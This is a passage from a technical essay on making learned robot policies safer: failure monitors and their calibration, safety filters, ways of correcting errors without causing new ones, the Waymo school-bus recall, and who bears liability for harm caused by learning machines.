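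A monitor that reads activations can update only when the policy runs, so action chunking delays its alarms even if the monitor itself is fast. ReAP's image scorer doesn't need the policy and takes about 10 milliseconds, so it can check for trouble between policy runs.

### How many failures do monitors detect?

Results from different studies are hard to compare. A version of SAFE had a balanced accuracy of 69% in tests by Liu and colleagues and 78–82% in tests by Park and colleagues, although both groups used the same simulated tasks and the same policy, OpenVLA. The two groups trained SAFE on different runs and set its alarms differently.

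Bhardwaj and colleagues ran several monitors on the same 600 simulated runs of the π0.5 policy, half of which failed. They measured the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a monitor scores a random failed run higher than a random successful one. Guessing gives 0.5. To test performance on new tasks, they trained the monitors on three of the six tasks and tested them on the other three, in all 20 possible combinations.

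| Monitor | Training uses failures? | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAIL-Detect, on images | No | 0.881 | 0.667 |
| FAIL-Detect, on activations | No | 0.904 | 0.634 |
| FIPER, unfamiliar images only | No | 0.874 | 0.661 |
| FIPER, differences between actions only | No | 0.793 | 0.843 |
| Sentinel, plan consistency only | No | 0.477 | 0.482 |
| SAFE, simplest version | Yes | 0.930 | 0.896 |
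| Progress probes | No | 0.909 | 0.900 |

The checks for unfamiliar inputs did much worse on new tasks, probably because everything about a new task is somewhat unfamiliar. Sentinel's plan check did no better than guessing, although this test left out the part of Sentinel that tracks progress. On another set of simulated tasks, Seligmann and colleagues found that the same plan check was the most accurate of six monitors with one policy and the least accurate with another.

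The area under the curve doesn't show how many failures a monitor detects at a usable threshold, or when. Bhardwaj and colleagues also set each threshold so that 5% of successful runs caused a false alarm, and counted how many failures had been detected at different points in the run. Robometer, in the last row, is a much larger model that estimates progress from video.

| Monitor | By a quarter of the run | By half | By three quarters | By the end |
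|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probes | 0% | 19% | 54% | 64% |
| SAFE, simplest version | 0% | 8% | 41% | 77% |
| SAFE, version with memory | 11% | 37% | 59% | 72% |
| Robometer, after extra training | 0% | 34% | 62% | 72% |

Even the best monitor missed nearly a quarter of the failures. Many alarms came late in the run, but some of the failures probably did too, so we would need to know how long before each failure the alarm came to judge the warning time. Park and colleagues marked when things began to go wrong in failed runs, and their monitor's alarms came close to that moment. An alarm at that point may be early enough to save a badly gripped plate, but not to stop an arm that is already about to hit somebody.

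There is less evidence from real robots. On new tasks with a real arm, the monitor by Park and colleagues had a balanced accuracy of 91% and 97%, compared with 80% and 88% for SAFE. These figures are averages over thresholds meant to permit false alarms in 15–25% of successful runs. At those rates, a home robot that could successfully complete 20 jobs a day could stop needlessly during three to five of them. Liu and colleagues report balanced accuracies of 71% for folding cloth, 90% for stacking plates and 80% for picking up cubes. Their robot recorded ReAP's alarms but did not act on them, so the trial doesn't show whether the alarms would have prevented harm.

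Bhardwaj and colleagues tested progress probes on six tasks with a real arm, using 20 runs per task. When they scored each moment of a run, they reported an average area of 0.78, the highest of all the monitors. But the simple mean of the six task results is 0.72, slightly below the 0.76 for FAIL-Detect on activations. The probes scored 0.26 on pouring coffee beans without spilling them, much worse than guessing. The researchers suggest that a spill alters so little of the image that the policy's activations may barely change. A monitor could miss the home robot spilling boiling water for the same reason.

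### Calibrating the alarm

Most of these monitors set their thresholds by conformal prediction. Suppose the home robot's makers record 99 successful runs and note the highest failure score in each. They sort these scores from lowest to highest and use the 95th as the threshold. A new successful run adds a hundredth score. If the new run is exchangeable with the others, meaning that every ordering of the 100 runs is equally probable, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. It causes a false alarm only if it takes one of the top five, so

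P(false alarm | successful run) ≤ 5/100 = 5%

More generally, for n successful runs and a permitted false alarm rate of α, the threshold is the score whose rank is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The method works however the monitor calculates the score.

The 5% is an average over all the sets of 99 runs that the makers might have recorded. An unlucky set makes the threshold too low, and for about 5% of sets the true false alarm rate is above 9%. A small set can also make the threshold too high. Seligmann and colleagues had only 20 successful runs per task for this step, and 21 × 0.95 rounds up to 20, so the threshold is the highest of the 20 scores. They point out that a single odd run can then raise it so far that the monitor misses many failures.

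Exchangeability is also a strong assumption. Gu and colleagues calibrate SAFE on familiar tasks and then use it on new ones, where successful runs may score quite differently. The home robot's makers would repeat this mistake if they recorded all 99 runs in their own test flats and then relied on the 5% figure in a customer's home.

Limiting false alarms does not limit missed failures. A monitor that ignored the robot and scored runs at random would still keep false alarms to 5%, but it would miss 95% of failures. To limit missed failures, the makers could record 99 failed runs and raise the alarm whenever a new run scores at or above the fifth-lowest of their scores. A new failed run would then go undetected at most 5% of the time, provided it was exchangeable with the recorded ones. This is feasible for failures such as dropped towels, but not for scalding, because collecting the data would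 require 99 scaldings.

When failures are rare, most alarms can be false even if the monitor has a low false alarm rate. Suppose the home robot fails in ten jobs out of 1,000, and the monitor detects 77% of failures and raises false alarms in 5% of successful jobs, like the simplest version of SAFE in the table. It will detect about eight of the ten failures and raise about 50 false alarms, so only about one alarm in seven will be correct. In the test, where half the runs were failures, about 94% of the alarms were correct. Gu and colleagues write that an alarm indicates failure with "nominal confidence" 1 − α, which could be misread to mean that 95% of alarms are correct when α is 0.05.

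### What the robot does after an alarm

Stopping is the obvious response to a detected error, but it isn't always safe. An arm clearing a table can usually stop safely, but if it has already pinned the woman's hand against the table, locking its joints keeps the hand trapped. A robot that stops while helping her out of a chair may leave her half standing with nothing to hold on to. A walking humanoid falls over if it loses power, possibly onto her.

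The makers therefore need a fallback, a simpler behaviour that leaves the robot and the people around it in a safe state. The arm could put the kettle down, the lifting robot could lower the woman back into the chair, and the humanoid could kneel. Engineers have long backed up complicated controllers with a simple, well-tested one that is ready to take over.

A fallback can also be dangerous, as when the Cruise car pulled over with a woman underneath it. The error that makes a fallback necessary may also make it fail. If steam has fogged the camera, the robot can't rely on a fallback that uses the camera to find a clear spot for the kettle. It could instead use its joint sensors to move its arm back along the path it just took, but this is safe only if nobody has moved into that path.

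The robot can also ask a person for help. *Robots That Ask for Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, a method that uses conformal prediction to decide when to ask. A language model lists several possible next steps and gives each a probability. The developers collect example situations in which they know the right step, and record the probability the model gave it. With 99 examples, they could use the fifth-lowest of these probabilities as a cut-off. If a new situation is exchangeable with the examples, the right step's probability will be at or above the cut-off at least 95% of the time. The robot acts if only one step reaches the cut-off and asks for help if several do.

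Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cut-off is 0.2 and the woman asks the home robot for her tablets. The model gives 0.55 to the heart pills, 0.35 to the vitamins and 0.1 to the tablet computer. The pills and the vitamins both pass the cut-off, so the robot asks which she means. The guarantee covers the choice of step but not the arm movement that follows, and it counts a mix-up of medicines the same as a mix-up of towels. The robot can ask a question before it starts moving, but once the arm is moving, the woman can't answer one in 0.3 seconds.

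A remote operator could take over after an alarm. If 10,000 robots each successfully completed 20 jobs a day, a 5% false alarm rate would produce 10,000 false alarms a day. At two minutes each, handling them would take about 42 people working eight-hour shifts. Because most of the alarms they saw would be false, these operators might stop paying attention, as Uber's test operator did in Tempe.

### Protection that needs no diagnosis

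Some protections work even if no monitor notices that anything is wrong. The simplest is a speed limit. A moving arm's energy is proportional to the square of its speed, so halving the speed cuts the energy of a collision to a quarter. A force limit stops the arm when sensors in its joints measure unexpected resistance. Neither limit requires the robot to locate people, but a force limit works only after contact has begun. The specification ISO/TS 15066 bases its pressure limits on measurements of pain in healthy adults, and a frail person may be injured more easily. Even with speed and force limits, a robot carrying a knife or a kettle of boiling water can still injure someone.

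Makers can also require a minimum distance between the robot and people. In a simplified form of the rule in ISO/TS 15066,

minimum distance = person's speed × (reaction time + stopping time) + robot's speed × reaction time + stopping distance + measurement error

The specification assumes that a person approaches at 1.6 m/s if the robot doesn't measure their speed. Suppose the home robot reacts in 0.1 seconds, stops in 0.2 seconds over 5 cm, and measures distances to within 10 cm. If its arm is moving at half a metre per second, it must stop when the woman comes within 68 cm. Most of that distance, 48 cm, allows for her movement. If the arm moves at half that speed and brakes with the same deceleration, the minimum distance falls to about 46 cm, which is still too far away to hand her a glass.

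A laser scanner can enforce such a distance without recognising people, because it stops the arm for anything it detects in the zone, even a chair. However, it can miss a hand above the level it scans.

### Safety filters

A safety filter lets the policy choose the robot's movements but changes any command that would break a safety rule. One common type uses a control barrier function, h, which is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the limit. For the home robot, h could be the distance between the gripper and the woman's hand, minus a margin of 10 cm. The filter picks the command closest to the policy's choice that satisfies

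rate of change of h ≥ −γh

The makers choose the constant γ. If the hand is still and the arm moves straight towards it at speed v, h shrinks at rate v, so the rule becomes v ≤ γh. With γ = 2 per second, the arm may move at up to 1 m/s when it is 60 cm from the hand, 0.4 m/s at 30 cm and 0.1 m/s at 15 cm. At 10 cm it may not come any closer. If the hand is 20 cm away and moving towards the arm at 0.3 m/s, the arm has to back away at 0.1 m/s or more.

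The filter's guarantee holds only if the arm can carry out the commands and the robot measures the hand's position correctly. If the robot measures the hand as 8 cm farther away than it is, the arm may come within 2 cm of it. The makers could add 8 cm to the margin if they knew that the error was never larger. But the distance often comes from a learned detector, and if the detector misses the hand altogether, the filter calculates as if no hand were there.

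*VLSA* adds this type of filter to existing vision-language-action models without retraining the policy. The filter still depends on correct information about the obstacles.

Reachability filters check whether the robot can still avoid harm from its current state. They use V(s), the best worst-case safety margin the robot can still achieve, which ShieldVLA estimates during training. While V(s) is well above zero, the policy controls the robot. When V(s) gets close to zero, the filter switches to the action that keeps V(s) highest. Because V(s) accounts for momentum, the filter switches earlier for a heavy kettle than for an empty cup, provided the kettle's weight is known.

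Calculating V exactly is impossible for most robots. An arm with seven joints has seven positions and seven speeds, and a grid with 20 values for each would have about 1.6 billion billion points. Researchers therefore train networks to estimate V, which removes the strict guarantee. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) calculated reachability within a learned world model, so that the filter could deal with harms that are hard to describe as distances. They used it to stop a real arm from spilling the contents of a bag. Such a filter could in principle prevent a scald, but it would rely on a world model that may be wrong about how boiling water moves.

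The protections assume very different amounts about perception:

| Protection | What the robot must know about people |
|---|---|
| Speed limit | Nothing |
| Force limit | Nothing until contact |
| Separation distance | Whether anything is within the zone |
| Control barrier function | Where each person is and how they are moving, with a known limit on the error |
| Reachability filter | The same, plus how people might move next, or a learned model that predicts this correctly |

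The protections near the top are more reliable, but they restrict the robot most or don't prevent some harms. A sensible design would combine protections, so that the arm is moving slowly if it hits a person the robot failed to notice.

### Do monitors separate harmful errors from harmless ones?

Santoro, Marino and Tamburrini wanted research to anticipate harmful errors in particular. The monitors described here predict whether the robot will fail at its task, and none ranks its alarms by expected harm. The real-arm tests by Bhardwaj and colleagues included putting a knife in a bowl and stacking wooden blocks, and a failure counted the same in both. Liu and colleagues call ReAP's output a risk score, but it measures how close a run is to failure. The score's training target rises steadily from 0 to 1 during every failed run, whether the robot breaks a plate or leaves a cube in the wrong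 place.

Training on task success can even make a monitor miss harm. A run in which the home robot knocks the woman's hand still counts as a success if the table ends up clear. The makers may include that run among the 99 that set the threshold, and if it scored highly, it raises the threshold. Fan and colleagues found safety violations in policies that nearly always completed their tasks, so this could happen often.

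Harm can also occur while the task seems to be going well. An arm that reaches smoothly to where the cup usually stands may give no sign of trouble when the woman's hand is there instead. Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that their monitor can miss a policy that ignores an instruction in a consistent way, and they warn against relying on it alone to keep people safe.

The makers could bring a monitor closer to the 2008 request without waiting for injuries. They could label spills, hard contacts and near misses in their recordings separately from failed tasks, and train the monitor to predict these events. They could also lower the alarm threshold whenever the arm carries something hot or sharp. Neither step requires a new kind of monitor, but the makers would have to check the false alarm rate at each threshold.

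Safety filters have the advantage of targeting particular harms, so one that keeps a robot's gripper away from hands doesn't react to a badly folded towel. But a filter protects only against the harms its designers have described. A control barrier function that keeps the gripper 10 cm from a person's hands would still let the arm pour boiling water into their lap.

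## How can one kind of error be corrected without causing others?

When a safety filter holds the home robot's arm back from the woman's hand, the policy has still produced the wrong movement and will probably produce it again. To remove the error itself, the makers have to change the policy. Santoro, Marino and Tamburrini wanted such corrections to be selective, making one class of error rarer without changing the robot's other behaviour.

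An invented repair shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the detector misses the woman in 2% of movements when steam from the kettle drifts past the camera, and in 0.1% of movements otherwise. The developers retrain it on steamy images, and its miss rate in steam falls to 0.2%. The retraining also makes it slightly worse at everything else, so its miss rate without steam rises to 0.3%. Steam affects two of the 50 movements a week with the woman in reach. The average number of misses per week is then

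before: 2 × 0.02 + 48 × 0.001 = 0.088

after: 2 × 0.002 + 48 × 0.003 = 0.148

The developers have removed nine tenths of the errors they targeted, but the robot now misses the woman about once every 7 weeks instead of once every 11. The repair would reduce misses overall only if steam affected more than a tenth of the movements.

### Recording what the robot did

Developers can't correct an error they don't know about. The ETHICBOTS case study of 2008 therefore proposed a black box in every learning robot. In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka similarly proposed that robots carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder, which would continuously store sensor readings and relevant information about the robot's internal state. They argued that investigators would need these records to find out why a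 robot had caused an accident and who was accountable for it.

For a learned policy, the recorder should also store the network's version, the instruction it received and any random numbers it used. Developers can then reproduce the movement by feeding the same images to the same network. They can also change one thing, such as removing the steam from the images, and see whether the robot still makes the error.

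Recording everything in a home is intrusive and takes a lot of storage. Three cameras that each produce 5 megabits of video per second would fill about 160 gigabytes a day, much of it showing the woman going about her life. The makers could overwrite the video every few minutes and keep it only after an alarm or a collision. But if the detector misses her and the arm happens not to hit her, nothing triggers the system to save the video, and the evidence of the near miss is lost.

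Winfield and Jirotka later worked on RoboTIPS, a project that staged robot accidents to develop methods of investigation. In 2022 they and two colleagues published a draft open standard for black boxes in social robots. IEEE 7001, a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, sets out what accident investigators should be able to learn from a system. Makers do not have to follow either document.

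The law requires some recording and reporting. The European Union's Machinery Regulation of 2023, which applies from January 2027, requires certain machines with learned safety functions to record data about their safety decisions and keep it for a year. European product safety law also requires manufacturers to report accidents in which a consumer product kills or seriously injures someone. In the United States, makers of consumer products must report a defect that could create a substantial hazard, even if nobody has been hurt. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes of automated cars since 2021. Its order covers crashes, so it doesn't require companies to report a car that drives illegally past a group of children without touching anyone.

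### Tracing an error to its cause

Once the developers have a record of an error, they can look for the training examples that contributed to it. They could remove one demonstration at a time, retrain the policy and see what changes, but with 3,000 demonstrations that would take 3,000 rounds of training. Influence functions, which Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought to modern machine learning in 2017, estimate the effect of each removal without retraining.

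Let L be the training loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. If the developers give a training example z slightly more weight, the loss on another case x changes in proportion to

−∇L(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The gradient ∇L measures how the loss on an example responds to a small change in each of the network's adjustable numbers, and H describes how the total training loss curves around their current values. A negative result means that more training on z would make the network better at x, while a positive one means that z contributes to the network's error on x.

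A robot's success depends on a whole series of actions, so the developers need to connect each demonstration to the outcome of a run. Agia does this with a method called CUPID, which he and his colleagues first published in 2025. In simplified form,

influence of a demonstration = average over test runs of (score of the run × the demonstration's effect on the log-probability of the actions in it)

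CUPID counts each successful run as +1 and each failed run as −1, so a demonstration gets a negative total if it mainly made the actions in failed runs more likely. Developers can remove such demonstrations or collect more like the helpful ones. On the simulated RoboMimic tasks, Agia and his colleagues used CUPID to select less than a third of the demonstrations, and training on only those matched the best diffusion policies. In tests on a real arm, CUPID also identified demonstrations that had taught the policy to rely on misleading cues.

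The home robot's makers could score each run as the negative of the harm it caused. CUPID would then rank demonstrations by how much they contributed to harm, which is close to what the three Naples researchers asked for. However, if the robot harms someone only once in 10,000 movements, the average would depend on very few harmful runs. The estimates are also approximate. Samyadeep Basu and colleagues found in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) that such estimates can be badly wrong for deep networks. If the detector fails because no training image contained steam, there is no faulty example to find.

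Another approach is to look inside the network. Vision-language-action models are built on language models, and Bear Häon and colleagues made use of this in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025). In certain layers, each artificial neuron adds a fixed list of numbers, scaled by how active the neuron is, to the network's running calculation. The researchers compared these lists with the model's internal codes for words and found groups of neurons associated with ideas such as speed or direction. If the "fast" neurons were active whenever the home robot hit something, the developers would have a clue to the cause, but the neurons might only be responding to the situation that caused the collision.

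### Teaching the robot from its own mistakes

The usual way to correct a policy is to give it better examples. DAgger, the training method that Ross and colleagues introduced in 2011, collects them in the situations that the robot's own errors lead to:

1. The developers train a policy on ordinary demonstrations.
2. The robot runs this policy, and the system records the situations it reaches.
3. An expert gives the right action for each of these situations.
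4. The developers add the new examples to all the old ones and train the policy again.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which a car can fall off the track. After about 15 rounds, the car no longer fell off. With a policy that learned only from the expert's own driving, the car kept falling off, even with more data, because the expert rarely drove near the edge.

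On a real robot, step 2 can be dangerous because a policy known to be faulty stays in control. People also find it hard to specify the right joint movements for a moment that has already passed. In later versions such as HG-DAgger (2019), a supervisor watches the robot and takes over when something seems about to go wrong, and the system learns from what the supervisor does.

The timing of a takeover is informative too, because the robot's actions just before it probably caused the trouble. In *Robot Learning on the Job* (2022), Huihan Liu and colleagues therefore gave those actions less weight in training and the supervisor's actions more. They report success rates 8% higher than the best earlier methods in simulation and 27% higher on real robots. However, supervisors intervene against errors they can see coming, and if the arm needs 0.3 seconds to reach the woman's hand, most would react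 too late.

Robots can also learn from the outcome of their own attempts. *A VLA That Learns From Experience* (Physical Intelligence, 2025) describes a method called RECAP. The robot attempts a task many times, sometimes with corrections from a person, and people label each attempt a success or failure. A second network learns to estimate the value of a situation. Each step subtracts one point and a failed run subtracts a large penalty, so if the robot is on course to succeed in 100 more steps, the value is about −100.

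Suppose the robot takes ten steps and ends up in a situation with a value of −120. The advantage of those ten steps is

−10 + (−120) − (−100) = −30

RECAP labels actions as good or bad according to their advantage, which is how much better off they leave the robot than expected. Actions that leave it 30 points worse off than expected, for example, have an advantage of −30. RECAP trains the policy on both good and bad actions, with the label as an extra input. When the robot is at work, the label is always "good", so the policy produces the kind of action that had that label in training.

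Physical Intelligence reports that RECAP more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate on some of the hardest tasks, including making espresso and folding varied laundry. One experiment came close to correcting a single kind of error selectively. It counted a folded T-shirt as a success only if the collar faced upwards, which the original policy often got wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, the robot succeeded 97% of the time.

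This shows that developers can target a particular fault, at least if it occurs often enough to practise on. The robot could get the collar wrong hundreds of times without hurting anyone, but the home robot's makers can't let it practise by making errors that scald people. RECAP also gives every failure the same penalty, so a crooked sleeve would count as much as a burn unless the developers changed the scoring. Each step also lowers the score, which rewards speed and could make a robot less careful around people if the score doesn't account for their safety.

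### Adjusting the network while it runs

Activation steering changes a robot's behaviour without retraining it. Häon and colleagues held groups of neurons associated with speed or direction at a chosen level of activity while OpenVLA and π0 were running. This changed how simulated robots and a real robot arm moved.

Developers can apply such a change in moments and undo it exactly, because it leaves the network's adjustable numbers unchanged. But the experiments altered broad features of the movement, and didn't show that steering can remove one kind of error without affecting other behaviour. The same neurons may also take part in calculations unrelated to speed. If the makers want the home robot to move slowly near hot liquids, a speed limit in the motor controller would be more dependable than holding the "slow" neurons active, which might not slow the arm enough.

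### Why new training can erase old skills

A neural network stores all its skills in the same adjustable numbers, so a change that improves one skill can damage another. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network to add one to other numbers and then trained it to add two. It soon lost most of its ability to add one, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

A little calculus shows when it happens. Let g_new be the gradient of the loss on the new examples and g_old the gradient on the old ones. A training step of size η moves the network's numbers by −η × g_new, which changes the loss on the old examples by about

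−η × (g_old · g_new)

If the two gradients point in broadly similar directions, the product in brackets is positive and the old skill improves too. If they point in opposing directions, the old skill gets worse, and training on new examples alone does not prevent this.

The simplest protection is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training data. DAgger does this automatically because it keeps every earlier example. Developers can also penalise changes to the network weights that mattered most for old skills. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), they freeze the original network and train a small addition to it. They can remove the addition if it causes problems, but while it is active it can affect everything the robot does.

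Large pretrained models seem to forget less than small networks. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) compared them with smaller policies trained from scratch. With a small amount of replay, the pretrained models sometimes showed no measurable forgetting. When their performance on an old task did drop, a little further training restored it. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) studied three vision-language-action models that learned a series of tasks by reinforcement learning. With LoRA and no special protection against forgetting, they forgot little or nothing.

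Other studies found substantial forgetting of a different kind. *ChatVLA* (2025) reports that training on robot data overwrote connections between images and words that the underlying model had already learned. Asher Hancock and colleagues saw a similar loss in *Actions as Language* (2025) and reduced it by describing robot movements in words, so that the new data looked more like the old. These results are compatible with the more encouraging ones, because a model can still be able to put a bowl on a plate after losing some of its general knowledge. For a home robot, that knowledge might include what a pill case or a burn looks like.

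The 2026 studies measured forgetting by the success rate on whole tasks, mostly in simulation, so they don't establish that a robot is as safe as it was before the repair.

### Checking that nothing else got worse

Software engineers rerun old tests after every change, a practice called regression testing. A conventional program usually gives the same answer each time, so one run per test is often enough. With a learned policy, developers have to compare error rates, and small increases are hard to detect.

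To compare an old error rate p₁ with a new one p₂, the number of trials needed for each version is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference in a two-sided test with a 5% risk of a false alarm. In the steam example, confirming the improvement from 2% to 0.2% takes about 520 trials per version, while detecting the rise from 0.1% to 0.3% without steam takes about 7,800. A team that runs 520 trials under each condition will therefore probably miss the rise, even though it will probably confirm the improvement.

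The developers also don't know where to look for damage. If they check 20 conditions separately, such as dim light, visiting children and patterned sleeves, they need 20 times as many trials. If each check has a 5% chance of showing a difference that isn't real, there is also a 64% chance that at least one of them will. To keep the overall risk of a false alarm near 5%, they need about 14,900 trials per version for each condition.

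The developers need fewer trials if they compare both versions on the same stored images, as they could after any update to the detector. If the update adds new misses and corrects none of the old ones, about 3,900 images would be enough to detect the rise from 0.1% to 0.3%. In *Positive-Congruent Training* (2021), Sijie Yan and colleagues call a case a "negative flip" if the old model got it right and the new one gets it wrong. An update can produce many negative flips even if it lowers the total error rate, so the researchers trained new models to avoid them by giving extra weight to examples the old model had classified correctly. The home robot's developers could give the most weight to images in which a miss would be dangerous.

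### Waymo's cars and stopped school buses

In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless cars repeatedly passed school buses that had stopped for children. Texas law requires drivers to stop and stay stopped while a school bus displays its stop signals. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to software released on 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September.

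The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. The August release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on. Waymo says the older feature had not caused this behaviour before. An update to one part of the software had made another part dangerous. The filing doesn't specify whether either part was learned.

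On 22 September, Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case, in which a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then passed it. In October, engineers investigating a rise in such events found the cause. Meanwhile, NHTSA opened an evaluation after an incident in Atlanta. It reasoned that there had probably been others, since the cars were driving about two million miles a week. Waymo tested a fix and installed it on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritised clearing the way over staying stopped for a school bus. When Waymo filed the recall on 10 December, it reported 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

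The Austin school district, whose buses carry cameras, had counted more violations. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter its lawyers sent to Waymo on 20 November, reports 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. In one, a car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Five of the 19 happened after Waymo assured the district, in a letter of 5 November, that updates were in place. Those five are weaker evidence against the fix than the district suggested, because Waymo was still installing it for most of that time.

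But violations continued after every car had the new software. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports a total of 23 in Austin by late January, and *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* (CBS News) reports two dozen or more. This means four or five happened in the roughly seven school weeks after the update. At the earlier rate there would have been about ten, and chance alone would produce five or fewer only about 5% of the time. So the fix probably helped, unless the cars were meeting fewer buses.

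One of the later violations had a different cause, and even a perfect repair of the August fault would not have prevented it. According to the NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car stopped for a school bus in Austin on 12 January. It then sent a human remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

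In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the fix had been adequate and what had caused the later incidents. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. The fix may still have reduced the rate of incidents, because the fault had been widespread for only about two months before it, while nearly a year had passed since. To use invented numbers, if there were 20 incidents in the nine weeks before the fix and 30 in the 50 weeks after it, the weekly rate would have fallen by nearly three quarters. Outsiders can't calculate the actual change because NHTSA's filing keeps the totals confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*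 (2026) points out.

Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). That would be an improvement, but a car can pass a bus illegally without getting a citation, and schools were closed for part of the period.

### When a rule or a narrower use is better

Developers can now make a particular error less common, as the T-shirt collar example shows, but they have little evidence that the rest of the robot's behaviour stays the same. If an error is rare and dangerous, it may be better to leave the policy unchanged and restrict what the robot can do.

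Engineers can write a rule by hand that overrides the learned policy. For example, a rule might keep a car stationary while a school bus is showing its stop signals. Engineers can read such a rule and work out most of its consequences before they use it. However, the rule still depends on the car recognising the signals, and if the bus's lights are stuck on, the car will wait until somebody intervenes. Rules can also conflict as they accumulate. A car that has stopped for a school bus and is blocking an ambulance would need another rule to decide whether to move.

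Restricting where or when a robot operates requires even less understanding of the fault. Waymo did this in two other recalls in 2026. It tightened limits on the weather its cars could drive in and updated their maps while it developed a remedy for the risk that they would drive into standing water on faster roads, according to NHTSA. It also restricted motorway driving because its cars were at risk of entering closed construction zones on motorways, according to a separate NHTSA notice. A car that stays off the motorway can't enter a construction zone there, whatever is wrong with its software. But it may have to take city streets instead, where it meets more pedestrians.

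The Austin school district asked for a similar restriction. It wanted Waymo's cars off the roads from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until the company could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Tanya Topka, head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it would comply. The district told CBS News that Waymo had refused.

The restriction would have prevented the violation at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, even though nobody had foreseen the remote assistant's mistake. It would also have closed the service for about eight hours of every school day, and some passengers would have travelled with human drivers instead. Human drivers also pass Austin's school buses illegally, though the number of violations has fallen from more than 10,000 a year, the figure Waymo gave CBS News, to a little over 7,000, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue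 to illegally pass school buses*. Waymo claims that its cars do better than people around school buses. If they commit fewer violations per bus encountered, keeping them off the road could have increased the total number of violations. Neither side published the rates needed to settle this.

The choice is easier for the home robot's makers. They could forbid the robot to carry boiling water as soon as they learned about the steam. The detector would be unchanged, so its miss rate without steam would remain at 0.1%, but the woman would have to pour her own tea or ask someone else to. The makers could lift the ban after a retrained detector had passed the 520 trials with steam and the 7,800 without.

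## Who is responsible for harm that nobody could predict?

The home robot's makers can't forbid it to carry boiling water until they learn that steam blinds the detector. If the arm scalds the woman before then, somebody has to pay for her treatment, and she may want to know whose fault it was. The makers could truthfully answer that nobody had known about the steam.

### The responsibility gap

With learning machines, such an answer may excuse everyone involved, as Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004). His argument has four steps:

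1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it. She must have known the relevant facts and been able to choose between different actions in light of them.
2. Nobody can predict what a learning machine will do in a particular situation, because its behaviour depends on what it has learned, often after leaving the factory.
3. Programmers, manufacturers and operators therefore lack the control that responsibility requires.
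4. Nobody else is a plausible candidate, so nobody is responsible.

Matthias thinks the operating manual determines who is responsible for harm caused by an ordinary machine. The manual describes how the machine behaves in normal use, and whoever switches it on accepts responsibility for that behaviour. A candle's owner is responsible if he burns down his house while using it properly, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. Nobody can write such a manual for a machine that changes its own behaviour. Matthias imagines an advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, that learns that galloping saves battery power and then runs into a small child. No programmer programmed it to gallop, and the parents had no reason to expect that it would.

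The second step is the weakest, because people can know how often a machine will fail without knowing when. Matthias argues in a footnote that even if 97% of lifts work within 1% of their best performance, this doesn't guarantee that a lift will make no errors, so it doesn't help to decide who is responsible. But we often blame people for risks they know only as rates. We blame a man who drives through a village at twice the speed limit, even though he can't predict whether he will hit anyone. Similarly, a company whose 10,000 home robots together miss about ten people a week doesn't know who will be in danger, but it can decide that ten is too many.

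The steam example supports Matthias's argument better, since the makers didn't know the failure rate in steam either. Whether that excuses them depends on whether they should have tried to find out. Matthias concedes something similar when he writes that a lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning about their dangers.

### Paying without being at fault

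Marino and Tamburrini replied that Matthias was mistaken to treat moral responsibility and legal liability together. Control may be necessary for moral blame, but courts have long made people pay for damage they neither controlled nor foresaw. Parents sometimes have to pay for what their children break, pet owners for what their animals do, and factory owners for damage their workers cause. Producers may have to pay even when their connection to the damage is looser, under the old legal principle *ubi commoda ibi incommoda*, meaning that whoever enjoys the benefits should also bear the drawbacks. On this view, a society that admits learning robots has to decide which kinds of damage it can tolerate and how to share the cost of compensation.

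Of these cases, the profiting producer is a closer match for the robot's maker than the parent is. The producer's liability rests on the expected profit, not on any failure of care. Parents are often liable because they failed to supervise or educate their children properly, which brings back the question of what they should have done.

Liability without fault also requires much less knowledge than Matthias's first step does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the company's 10,000 robots miss about 520 people a year and one miss in 100 causes an injury costing €20,000. The injuries then cost about €104,000 a year, or roughly €10 per robot, and an insurer can charge for that without predicting any particular accident.

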